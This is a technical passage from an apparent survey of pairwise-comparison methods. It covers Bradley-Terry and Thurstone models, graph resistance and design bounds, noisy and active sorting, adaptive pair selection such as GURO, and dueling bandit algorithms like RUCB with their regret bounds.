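| Cycle A–B–C–D–A | 150 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.50 |
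| All six pairs | 100 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.67 |

On the path, 200 comparisons give each edge a conductance of 50 and a resistance of 0.02. The current from A to D crosses three edges in series, so the variance is 0.06. In the star it crosses two, so the variance is 0.04.

When judges compare all six pairs, each edge has a conductance of 25. The direct edge from A to D contributes 25, and the routes through B and through C contribute 12.5 each. The total is 50, so the variance of the estimated margin between A and D is 1/50, or 0.02. The edge between B and C carries no current because both ends have the same voltage, so the 100 comparisons of B with C add no information about the margin between A and D.

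If we cared only about A and D, we could use all 600 comparisons on that pair and reduce the variance to 0.007, but we would learn nothing about B or C.

The routes between items matter less when there are many items and the graph is well connected. For such designs, if judges compare each pair at most once, Han and colleagues prove that the resistance between two items is close to the sum of two terms, one for each item, and each term depends only on how many comparisons that item took part in. If two nearly equal items have each been compared with 100 others, the variance of their margin is about 4 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.08. It makes little difference which items those were or whether the two were ever compared with each other.

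The resistance formula accounts for random error but not bias. Han and colleagues show that bias can dominate when there are many items. In their example, judges compare each of two items L times with every one of the other items, and the true margin between the two is 1.39. With 10,000 other items and L = 100, their formulas give a standard error of 0.003 and a bias of 0.0075. Each of the other items gives an indirect estimate of the margin that is slightly too large on average. Averaging thousands of these estimates removes the noise but not the bias they share, so a confidence interval based on the resistance alone would usually miss the true margin. Han and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when the resistance between the two items is large enough relative to the graph's overall connectivity.

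### How the error grows with the number of items

The four designs in the table differ by at most a factor of three, but the differences become much larger with more items. Shah and colleagues study how the sum of squared errors in all d scores grows with d when judges make n comparisons, spread evenly over the edges of a graph. They consider the worst case over all scores within a known limit. The last column below gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in a single score, calculated from the resistance formula for 100 near-equal items and 100,000 comparisons.

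| Graph | Pairs compared | Order of the squared error | Typical error per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n | 0.04 |
| Expander | A few opponents per item, with no group nearly cut off | d²/n | 0.05 (six random opponents each) |
| Star | One central item with each of the others | d²/n | 0.06 |
| Barbell | Every pair within each half, and one pair across | at least d³/n | 0.17 |
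| Cycle | Neighbours in a ring | at least d³/n | 0.18 |
| Path | Neighbours in a line | at least d³/n | 0.26 |

A path would need about 34 times as many comparisons as the complete graph to reach the same accuracy.

The order d²/n is the best that any design can achieve, and Shah and colleagues explain why through the connectivity. Their upper bound on the squared error is proportional to

d / (λ₂ n).

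Because the weights are shares of all comparisons, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian always sum to 2. One of them is zero and λ₂ is the smallest of the other d − 1, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(d − 1). The complete graph reaches this limit, and expanders and stars come within a constant factor of it. For all of these graphs λ₂ is of order 1/d, so the bound becomes d²/n.

For the path, λ₂ is only of order 1/d³, so the upper bound is d⁴/n, while the lower bound is d³/n. The gap arises because λ₂ describes the pattern of score differences that is hardest to detect, and the upper bound applies that value to every pattern. In a barbell, for example, only one pattern is very hard to detect, the one that raises all the scores in one half and lowers all those in the other.

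Resistance gives a more precise answer because it accounts for all the patterns. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) treat each edge as a one-unit resistor and assume k comparisons per edge. They prove that, once k is large enough, the relative error in the estimated strengths grows as the square root of the ratio of resistance to k, up to logarithms and factors that depend on how unequal the strengths are. On a path, the average resistance between two nodes is proportional to d, and n comparisons in total give about n/d per edge, so the squared error is of order d³/n, which matches the lower bound of Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues had left open whether a square grid is optimal. Resistance across a grid grows only logarithmically with its size, so the error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

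Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, later determined the best achievable rate for any fixed graph up to a constant factor, again for large k. A simple method achieves this rate. It converts each pair's win fraction into an estimated margin, then fits scores to these margins by least squares, with weights based on the observed outcomes.

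The barbell is probably the most instructive of the bad designs, since it can arise by accident. Suppose there are two leagues of 50 near-equal players. Every pair within a league plays ten games, and one player from each league plays the other ten times, for a total of 24,510 games. The estimated margin between two players in the same league has a standard error of 0.13. For players in different leagues it is usually 0.66, because every estimate across the leagues depends on the same ten games. If the organisers moved 990 games from within the leagues to the pair that links them, the standard error across leagues would fall to 0.19, and the one within leagues would barely change. So the barbell's poor rate depends on spreading the comparisons evenly over the pairs that play each other.

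The complete graph takes at least d(d − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend an expander with few opponents per item when the budget is small. Pairs can also be chosen at random, but some item is likely to be left out altogether until each item has about ln d opponents on average, which for 1,000 items means about 3,450 pairs in total. Han and colleagues prove that all the estimated margins converge to the true ones if the average number of opponents grows faster than (ln d)². Some pairs can be much more likely to be chosen than others, as long as even the least likely pair has a high enough chance.

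### Tests with simulated and human judges

Shah and colleagues simulated comparisons under Thurstone's model on several graphs. They generated the true scores in six ways, including some designed to be hard for a particular graph, and averaged 40 runs for each setting. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and the barbell had the highest. For the complete graph and the star, the error scaled as d²/n in every case.

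They then ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small tasks for pay. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between American cities. These questions have true answers, so the researchers could measure the error directly. Each experiment had 140 workers, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to a path, a barbell, a grid, an expander or a complete graph. Each estimate used the answers of five workers.

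The complete graph did best and the path worst, which generally agrees with the theory. This is encouraging because real workers don't follow Thurstone's model exactly, and Shah and colleagues warn that departures from it can sometimes change the outcome. But the experiments are small, with about 28 workers per graph, and they provide little evidence about matters of taste, where there is no true answer.

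All these results assume that every judge's answers come from one shared set of scores, with independent noise. If one group compares A with B and another group with different tastes compares B with C, the sum of the two margins may not match anyone's preference between A and C.

The choice of graph also affects whether we can detect such problems. A path or a star has d − 1 edges, and there are d − 1 margins to estimate, so the scores can match the observed win fractions perfectly whether or not the model is right (as long as no fraction is 0 or 1). We can check the model only if the graph contains loops, where two routes between the same items should give the same margin. The complete graph on four items has three more edges than it needs to connect them, and each extra edge provides one check. These checks are a good reason to include some extra pairs even when a star would be precise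 enough.

### Choosing the best of several items

We could show m items at a time instead of two and ask for the best. Shah and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. The standard model for such choices is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing an item is its strength divided by the total strength of the items shown. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

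They find that, for any fixed m, the best achievable squared error is still of order d²/n, where n is now the number of choices. The value of m affects only the constant factor. They restrict the result to small m because people find it hard to compare many things at once, and they cite a recommendation to show no more than seven.

When all items are equally good under the Plackett-Luce model, a design that spreads the choices evenly over all possible sets of m items gives information proportional to 1 − 1/m.

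| Items shown | Information relative to a pair | Choices needed to match 1,000 pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 667 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 583 |

Choosing one item from m always gives less than twice as much information about the scores as choosing from a pair, however large m is. A choice among four has an entropy of up to two bits, compared with one bit for a pair, but it gives only 1.5 times as much information about the scores because it doesn't reveal the order of the three rejected items. Showing four items is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as showing two. Shah and colleagues add that choices may become noisier as m grows, and that finding the best m would require a more detailed model of how people choose.

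### Choosing pairs in advance

In the theory of optimal experimental design, the designer chooses what share of the comparisons each pair gets in order to make the variances implied by the information matrix as small as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) relate the collection of preference data to this older field in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They also find that connectivity affects how many comparisons a Bradley-Terry fit needs.

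The best design depends on which variances matter. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance over all margins, which is the average resistance. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the scores by maximising the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the information matrix. An E-optimal design maximises the second-smallest eigenvalue, which protects against the worst pattern of errors. If only one margin matters, we can minimise its variance.

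When all the items are equally good, comparing every pair equally often is optimal under the first three criteria. This is because the nonzero eigenvalues then have a fixed sum, and each of these criteria is best when the eigenvalues are all equal, as they are for the complete graph.

When the items differ in quality, the information matrix also depends on the scores, through p(1 − p), so designers need to know something about the scores they want to estimate. Each design in the following table again has 600 comparisons, but the second column of variances assumes that A, B, C and D are evenly spaced, with a margin of 3 between neighbours.

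| Pairs compared | Variance of A–D margin, near-equal items | Variance of A–D margin, neighbours 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Path A–B–C–D | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Star with B at the centre | 0.04 | 2.14 |
| All six pairs | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The path goes from worst to best. Half of the complete design's comparisons are between items with margins of 6 or 9, where the better item almost always wins and the answers give almost no information. The star depends on comparisons of B with D, which have a margin of 6, while the path compares only neighbours.

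A designer can deal with the unknown scores by assuming they are equal, estimating them from a small pilot study, or averaging the criterion over a range of plausible scores. Assuming equality is reasonable when the scores are close, but the table shows how poor the resulting design can be when they are not.

Bong and Rinaldo analyse a compromise between the path and the complete graph. Suppose that the scores of d items are evenly spaced from −B to B, and that judges compare each item only with those within W places of it in the ranking, T times per pair. The bound on the squared error is then proportional to

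d³ exp(4BW/d) / (T W³).

Widening the band improves connectivity, which increases the W³ in the denominator, but it also adds more lopsided pairs, which increases the exponential. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when the largest score gap between compared items is about 1. Since this is an upper bound, that gap is only a rough guide.

The earlier bound of Shah and colleagues has exp(4B) in place of exp(4BW/d), because it assumes that any compared pair could have the largest possible margin. With 100 items, B = 4 and W = 25, exp(4B) is about 9 million and exp(4BW/d) is about 55. Bong and Rinaldo simulated 100 items with five comparisons per compared pair, and the way the errors changed with B and W matched their own bound much more closely than the earlier one.

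They acknowledge that this design relies on prior knowledge of the scores, since comparing only close neighbours requires knowing roughly where each item ranks. They suggest that it could arise without such knowledge if each new pair were chosen using the latest estimates, but leave the theory of that case to future work.

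## Choosing the next comparison to recover a full ranking

An adaptive, or active, method sees each answer before choosing the next pair, so it learns roughly where each item ranks as it goes. The number of comparisons this saves is easiest to calculate when every answer is correct.

### Sorting without errors

There are n! ways to order n items. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and any method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8, so ranking them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, while comparing every pair would take 45. For large n, the bound is close to n log₂ n.

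Sorting algorithms come close to the bound because each comparison rules out about half of the orders that are still possible. Binary insertion sort, for example, adds items to a sorted list one at a time. It compares each new item with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of the half where the new item belongs, and so on until only one position is left.

| Items | Possible pairs | Lower bound on answers | Binary insertion sort, worst case |
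|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 8,977 |

Random pairs do much worse. Suppose C and D are neighbours in the true order. Every other item is above both or below both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is higher. The same is true of every pair of neighbours. Ten items have nine such pairs, and the chance that 22 randomly chosen pairs include all nine is about 1 in 1,800. An even chance requires 42 of the 45 possible pairs. The neighbours are also unknown when a sorting algorithm starts, but it uses earlier results to choose later comparisons, and this leads it to every neighbouring pair.

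### Items as points in space

Even n log₂ n questions can be too many for a person to answer. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) reduces the number by assuming that the items have known positions in a d-dimensional space and that a person ranks them by their distance from an unknown point. For example, the items might be coffees placed by strength and acidity, and the unknown point would be the drinker's ideal coffee.

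Asking whether someone prefers coffee A to coffee B is then the same as asking whether their ideal point is closer to A or to B. The points equally far from A and B form a boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The answer shows which side of this boundary the ideal point is on. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into cells, and all the points in a cell produce the same ranking.

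Counting the cells shows how much the assumption helps. There are about n²/2 planes, and N planes cut d-dimensional space into roughly Nᵈ/d! cells, so the number of rankings is about

n²ᵈ / (2ᵈ d!).

Jamieson and Nowak also give an exact recursive formula for the number of possible rankings. Ten coffees described by two attributes have 916 possible rankings instead of 3.6 million, so the lower bound drops from 22 answers to 10. For 100 coffees, the bound drops from 525 to 24.

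Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the items in random order.
2. Take the next item and consider its comparison with each earlier item in turn.
3. If the dividing plane cuts the region where the ideal point could still be, ask the question and discard the part of the region that the answer rules out.
4. If the plane misses the region, all the remaining possibilities give the same answer, so fill it in without asking.

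The region soon becomes small. Once the algorithm has ranked k items, the chance that the plane between a new item and a given earlier one cuts the region is at most of order d/k². There are k earlier items, so the new item requires about d/k questions. Over all n items, the total is proportional to d log n.

This is an average over all possible rankings, treated as equally likely. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items include a ranking that takes at least n − 1 questions to confirm. But in simulations with 100 randomly placed items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of questions. Choosing pairs at random is still inefficient, because most of their planes miss the relevant region. For 100 items in two dimensions, random selection needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for an even chance of identifying the ranking.

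If answers are sometimes wrong but errors are independent, the algorithm can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With 100 items and a 10% error rate, 32 votes per question are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of getting the whole ranking right.

Repeating a comparison doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. Jamieson and Nowak handle this case by using comparisons with other items as votes. To decide between A and B, their algorithm picks items that may lie between them. If the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A, and the reverse pattern counts as a vote for B. When too few items could lie between A and B, the algorithm leaves one of the two out, so it guarantees only a partial or approximate ranking.

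They tested this version on people's judgements of the similarity between 100 sounds, ranking the sounds by their similarity to each one in turn. With positions in two dimensions, the algorithm used 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of all pairs. Rankings calculated directly from the positions disagreed on 23%, so most of the error came from assuming that two dimensions are enough. The researchers had calculated these positions from the full set of similarity judgements, so the algorithm reduces the number of questions only if the positions are available from another source.

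### Sorting with errors

When the items' positions aren't known, a single wrong answer can make a sorting algorithm rank an item far from its correct place. Inserting an item into a list of 1,000 takes about ten answers, and at a 10% error rate the chance that all ten are right is 35%. One remedy is to repeat every question about log n times, which raises the total number of questions from order n log n to order n (log n)².

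We can avoid much of this repetition by stopping once the answers about a pair are clear enough. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and we fix the number of answers in advance, we need nine to bring the risk of a wrong majority below 0.1%. If we instead stop as soon as one item is four wins ahead, we need only five answers on average, and the risk of choosing the wrong item is lower.

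Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, determined the minimum cost when every answer has the same probability q of being wrong. For large n, the necessary and sufficient number of comparisons is n log₂ n multiplied by

1/(1 − h(q)) + 1/((1 − 2q) log₂((1 − q)/q)),

where h is the entropy of an answer. The first term is the cost of finding each item's approximate place, since a noisy answer gives at most 1 − h(q) bits about the order. The second is the cost of checking neighbours. There are n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the chance of a mistake on each must be below about 1/n for the whole list to be right.

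| Chance of a wrong answer | Gap | Finding places | Checking neighbours | Total (multiples of n log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 34.4 | 8.5 | 43.0 |

One algorithm first sorts a small random sample of the items, uses it to divide the other items into short groups, and then sorts each group much more carefully.

Sometimes each pair can be compared only once, for example when two teams meet once in a season. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, show that we then can't expect to recover the exact order. In their model, comparisons with other items still give no information about the order of two neighbours, so we have only one noisy answer to go on. However, the order that contradicts the fewest results is close to the true one. With high probability, its items are off by a bounded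 number of places on average, and none is off by more than order log n. An adaptive algorithm can find such an order with about n log n comparisons, but its running time grows steeply as the gap shrinks.

*Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) proves that, with N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, an algorithm can rank n items so that none lands more than about n²/N places from its true position, up to logarithmic factors. When N is close to n log n, this bound is about as large as the length of the list, so it guarantees almost nothing.

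### The cost of separating neighbours

In practice, the error rate is not the same for every pair. Neighbours usually have the smallest gaps, and an exact ranking has to get all of them right. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, study adaptive methods that don't know the gaps in advance. Under mild conditions, the number of comparisons must be at least of order

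log(n/error) × Σ 1/gap(i)²,

where error is the allowed chance of a wrong ranking and gap(i) is the smaller of item i's gaps with its neighbours. There is also a smaller term for not knowing the gaps. Their own algorithm matches this bound, up to a constant, if strong stochastic transitivity holds.

A single near-tie can dominate the sum. If ten items all have gaps of 0.10 with their neighbours, the sum is 1,000. If one of those gaps shrinks to 0.01, the sum rises to 20,800, and the two items on either side of that gap account for 96% of it. An adaptive method can concentrate its comparisons on the near-tie, but it can't reduce the number needed to resolve it.

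The alternative is to accept an approximate ranking, which may misorder only pairs with gaps below some tolerance ε. Ren and colleagues cite earlier algorithms that find one with on the order of n log(n/error)/ε² comparisons, however small the true gaps are, under strong transitivity and a related condition on how gaps add. This is usually sensible, since swapping two nearly tied items rarely matters.

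### Why assuming Bradley-Terry saves so little

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) shows that assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed to recover a ranking by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no preference probability is close to 0 or 1. This holds even though, under the model, comparisons with third items help to order two neighbouring items.

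One algorithm ranks items by their Borda scores without making assumptions about the preference matrix. In each round, it compares every unplaced item with a randomly chosen opponent and updates the item's fraction of wins. Once an item's confidence interval is far enough from those of its competitors, the algorithm fixes its place and stops comparing it, except as an opponent for other items. The number of comparisons is of order Σ 1/D(i)², up to logarithmic factors, where D(i) is the difference between item i's Borda score and that of its closest neighbour.

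A fixed design can't stop early for the easy items. For ten items whose Borda scores are 0.05 apart, except for one pair that is 0.005 apart, the sum of each item's inverse squared gap to its nearest neighbor is 83,200. If every item gets as many comparisons as the hardest pair needs, the corresponding total is 400,000. If all the scores are evenly spaced, every item is equally hard to place, and this kind of adaptivity saves very little on a full ranking. It can still save a lot when we only need to divide the items into a few large groups, because most items are then far from a boundary.

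Heckel and colleagues then prove a lower bound containing the same sum for every algorithm designed for answers that follow a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. The sum reappears because two items with nearly equal Borda scores also have nearly equal scores in the model, so they have nearly the same chance of beating any opponent. An answer gives information proportional to the square of the small difference between those chances. We can also compare the two items through a third, but no third item makes this much more informative than a direct comparison.

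The lower bound also includes a constant that depends on how close the preference probabilities can get to 0 or 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the constant is 0.164 if all the probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. If they can be as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99, it falls to about 0.000008, and the bound no longer rules out a large reduction in the number of comparisons.

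When the better item always wins, sorting finds the top item with order n log n comparisons, while the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs order n² log n because it keeps comparing items with random opponents even when the result is easy to predict. In their simulations with ten items, however, it needed fewer comparisons than two methods designed for more structured preferences, except when the largest preference probability was very close to 1.

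They also replaced a fraction of the entries in a Bradley-Terry preference matrix with random numbers. The other two methods then failed very often, while their own algorithm stayed accurate. These simulations only involved finding the top item, but they suggest that when most pairs are fairly close, assuming the model helps little if it is right and can do a lot of harm if it is wrong.

### Algorithms that pick the most informative pair

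The methods above come with guarantees, but their constants are often too cautious for a small budget. Many practical algorithms instead estimate how useful each possible question would be and ask the best one. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, use expected information gain in a loop of four steps:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each item's score, representing what we believe before seeing any answers.
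2. For each candidate pair, calculate the expected information gain about the scores.
3. Show a judge the pair with the highest value.
4. Add the answer to the data, re-estimate all the scores, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Earlier algorithms saved time in step 4 by updating only the two items in the latest comparison. Mikhailiuk and colleagues found that this leads to worse choices as the data accumulate. They update every item and save time in step 2 instead, by usually skipping pairs whose outcome is already obvious. They report more accurate scores than existing methods on simulated data and on image and video quality data. The simulated test favours their algorithm because the answers came from the same kind of model that it assumes.

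But learning more about the scores doesn't always help determine the order. Bergström and colleagues designed an alternative, GURO (Greedy Uncertainty Reduction for Ordering), that chooses pairs using their bound on the ordering error. It changes only step 2 of the loop. For each pair, it multiplies p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, by the standard error of the estimated margin. The product approximates the standard error of the predicted probability.

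When the margin is already fairly well estimated, expected information gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared standard error. GURO therefore gives relatively more weight to close pairs, and the two rules can disagree:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference probability | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard error of the margin | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.016 | 0.023 |
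| GURO's criterion | 0.075 | 0.054 |

Expected information gain favours pair 2, because its margin is less certain. But pair 2's estimated margin is 2.2, nearly four standard errors from zero, so we already know which of its items is better. GURO picks pair 1, whose order is still unknown.

Bergström and colleagues first tested the two rules by ordering 200 chest X-rays by age, with simulated answers. Expected information gain initially improved as fast as GURO but levelled off at a higher error. They say this is because it avoids pairs on which annotators disagree, and such pairs may need several comparisons to order correctly.

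They then used three collections of human answers. A pre-trained neural network turned each image or text into a list of attributes.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Comparisons | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageClarity | Which version of an image is more distorted | 100 | 27,730 | 63 |
| WiscAds | Which political advertisement is more negative about an opponent | 935 | 9,528 | 162 |
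| IMDB-WIKI-SbS | Which person looks older | 6,072 | 110,349 | 75 |

Each method's ordering was scored by how often it contradicted a held-out 10% of the comparisons. GURO matched or beat the other selection rules on all three datasets, but the choice of rule made only a modest difference on ImageClarity.

The choice of model often mattered more than the rule for choosing the next comparison. On the other two datasets, models that computed scores only from attributes improved quickly and then stalled, because the attributes were not detailed enough for a fine ordering. TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores attributes, improved slowly but kept improving. A hybrid model, which adds a correction for each item to its attribute-based score, improved quickly without stalling. When the researchers added 3,072 new photographs after 10,000 comparisons, the attribute-based model's error barely rose,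 the hybrid's rose moderately, and TrueSkill's rose sharply.

These tests probably understate the differences between selection rules. The algorithms could only request answers that annotators had already given, so they often ended up with similar sets of comparisons.

All these loops are greedy, since they score each question only by what its own answer would reveal. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose a rule that also counts how much an evaluation would help in deciding what to evaluate later. Their algorithm can request ratings as well as comparisons, and it uses comparisons to refine the order of the top items as it becomes clearer which items are good. It is designed to find the best few items rather than a full ranking.

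### When adaptive choice helps little

A fixed or random choice of pairs may be enough to recover a rough order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) ranks paintings in groups of 50, each with 1,225 possible pairs. In a pilot study with an AI model as the judge, scores from 612 pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from all the pairs. The correlation is higher because the 612 pairs are included in the full set, but choosing the pairs more carefully could still have improved the scores only slightly.

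Very small budgets also leave little room for improvement. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports that, with 8 to 256 comparisons, the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues estimated Borda scores about as accurately as simply counting wins. The algorithm saves comparisons by dropping items whose places are settled, but its confidence intervals were so wide that many pairs remained unresolved.

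A wrong model can lead to poorly chosen questions as well as inaccurate final estimates. When Bergström and colleagues took their attributes from an untrained network, the attribute-based models could not order the photographs at all, whichever rule was used to choose the pairs. With the same attributes, the hybrid version of GURO did about as well as TrueSkill. Including some randomly chosen pairs is an easy precaution, because they can reveal errors that the algorithm's own choices would miss.

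Adaptive methods also lose some of their advantage when many annotators work at once, because the algorithm must choose a whole batch of pairs before seeing any answers. Bergström and colleagues note that a deterministic rule would fill the batch with copies of a single pair. They suggest a version of GURO that estimates the uncertainty from random samples, so that its choices vary. Mikhailiuk and colleagues choose n − 1 pairs that connect all the items, so every item appears in each batch, favoring pairs with high expected information gain.

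Finally, the guarantees for repeated questions assume that each answer is independent of earlier ones, but people who remember their last answer may repeat it. This also matters when tastes differ across a population. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that ranking items by average utility can then require several independent answers from each person on the same task. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility.

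Answers can also depend on the order of the questions, because judges get tired or change their standards as they see more items. A fixed design can randomise the order so these effects fall equally on all pairs. An adaptive algorithm tends to schedule the closest pairs last, when judges are most tired, even though those answers matter most for the final order.

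## Finding the best item with dueling bandits

When we only need the best item, we don't have to rank the others, so we can stop comparing an item once we know that another one beats it. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the standard version of this task, called the dueling bandit problem. In each round, the algorithm can compare any two of K items or an item with itself. The name comes from the older bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees what each play pays out.

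The main example is a company that installs a search engine with K built-in ranking methods. For each query, the engine mixes the results of two methods into one list, and the user's clicks show which method they prefer. Employees rely on these results while the engine is still learning, so every duel that involves a poor method gives them worse results.

### Regret

Regret measures this cost. If w is the Condorcet winner, the item that beats every other one more than half the time, the regret of a duel between i and j is

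(gap(w,i) + gap(w,j)) / 2,

and an algorithm's regret is the total over all T rounds. (Yue and colleagues leave out the division by two.) The bandit papers discussed earlier measured regret as lost reward, but here there are no rewards, only preference probabilities.

Consider three items with this preference matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| **2** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
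| **3** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Item 1 beats both of the others and item 3 beats item 2, so the items have a total order of 1, 3, 2. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, because it would require item 1 to beat item 2 with probability at least 0.90. The possible duels that involve item 1 or separate the other two are:

| Duel | Regret | Weak regret | What we can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
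| 1 against 2 | 0.005 | 0 | Item 2 loses to item 1, after very many duels |
| 1 against 3 | 0.200 | 0 | Item 3 loses to item 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.205 | 0.010 | Item 2 loses to item 3 |

The only duel without regret is the best item against itself, and its outcome provides no information. The duel with the highest regret is the quickest way to rule out item 2. An algorithm therefore has to accept some regret to learn which item is best, then stop incurring regret for information it no longer needs.

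Weak regret, which Yue and colleagues also define, counts only the better of the two items. It suits cases where the user can take the one they prefer. The conflict is much milder here, because the best item can duel any opponent without adding regret.

Interleaved Filter eliminates items until one is left, then duels that item with itself for the remaining rounds. To eliminate items, it duels a current favourite with each remaining item in turn. It drops an item once the results show with enough confidence that the favourite is better, and it replaces the favourite once they show that another item is better. The analysis assumes strong stochastic transitivity, and the algorithm needs the total number of rounds, T, in advance to set the required confidence level.

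### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, remove both requirements. Their algorithm, RUCB, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it can run for any number of rounds. Each round t has four steps:

1. For every pair, calculate an optimistic estimate of the probability that i beats j. This is i's fraction of wins plus a bonus of √(α ln t / n(i,j)), where n(i,j) is the number of duels between them and α is a constant above 1/2. An item's estimate against itself is fixed at 1/2.
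2. Pick a candidate at random from the items whose optimistic estimates are at least 1/2 against every opponent. If there are none, pick any item.
3. Pick the opponent with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the candidate. The candidate is itself one of the options, with its estimate of 1/2.
4. Hold the duel and record the winner.

Suppose α is 0.51 and two items have been compared 100 times by round 1,000. The bonus is then 0.19. An item that won 30 of these duels has an optimistic estimate of 0.49, so it can't be the candidate. With 35 wins, its estimate would be 0.54, and it could still be the best.

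Step 2 uses optimistic estimates for the candidate, while step 3 uses them for its opponents, so the candidate duels itself only when there is high confidence that nothing else beats it. The bonus grows slowly for pairs that haven't been compared recently, so the algorithm rechecks them from time to time. Regret grows in proportion to ln T. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first version had a bound of order K² ln T, and that a later version added a randomised step to reduce this to K ln T.

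RUCB is inefficient on the three-item example. It soon stops choosing item 2 as the candidate, because item 2 loses 90% of its duels with item 3. But when item 1 is the candidate, step 3 uses only item 2's results against item 1, not its losses to item 3. RUCB therefore keeps matching items 1 and 2 until the bonus falls below 0.01, which takes about 70,000 duels in a run of a million rounds and adds about 350 to the regret.

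### How many duels it takes to rule out an item

To find out how much of this regret is unavoidable, Komiyama and colleagues consider any algorithm whose regret eventually grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the preference matrix, as long as a Condorcet winner exists. They prove that, for each losing item i and large T, such an algorithm must on average collect at least

Σ n(i,j) × KL(p(i,j), 1/2) ≥ ln T,

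where the sum runs over the items j that beat i. The divergence KL measures how strongly each duel counts against the hypothesis that i and j are evenly matched.

The evidence adds up across opponents because i can be the Condorcet winner only if it beats all of them, so all its losing records would have to be bad luck. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (2026) starts from the same idea in a more general theory of choosing the best option. In that theory, being wrong about the winner means that some challenger beats every opponent, so the data must make this implausible for each challenger.

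An algorithm can collect all the evidence against i from one opponent. The regret from doing so is the number of duels needed times the regret of each:

| Item to rule out | Opponent | Divergence per duel | Duels, as a multiple of ln T | Regret per duel | Regret, as a multiple of ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.368 | 2.7 | 0.205 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.368 | 2.7 | 0.200 | 0.54 |

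The simpler measure 1/gap² gives about 10,000 duels against item 1 and 6 against item 3, before multiplying by the same confidence factor. Both figures are roughly twice the exact ones, but their ratio is similar. A duel against item 3 reveals far more about item 2 than a duel against the best item does, even though item 3 is not a contender.

The lowest possible regret is the sum of the regret from testing each losing item against the opponent that keeps that item's total regret smallest. In the example, this is 1.1 ln T, or about 15 after a million rounds. An algorithm that tests both losing items only against the winner has a regret of at least 25.5 ln T, or about 350. Komiyama and colleagues also prove that knowing in advance that the items have a total order doesn't lower the bound.

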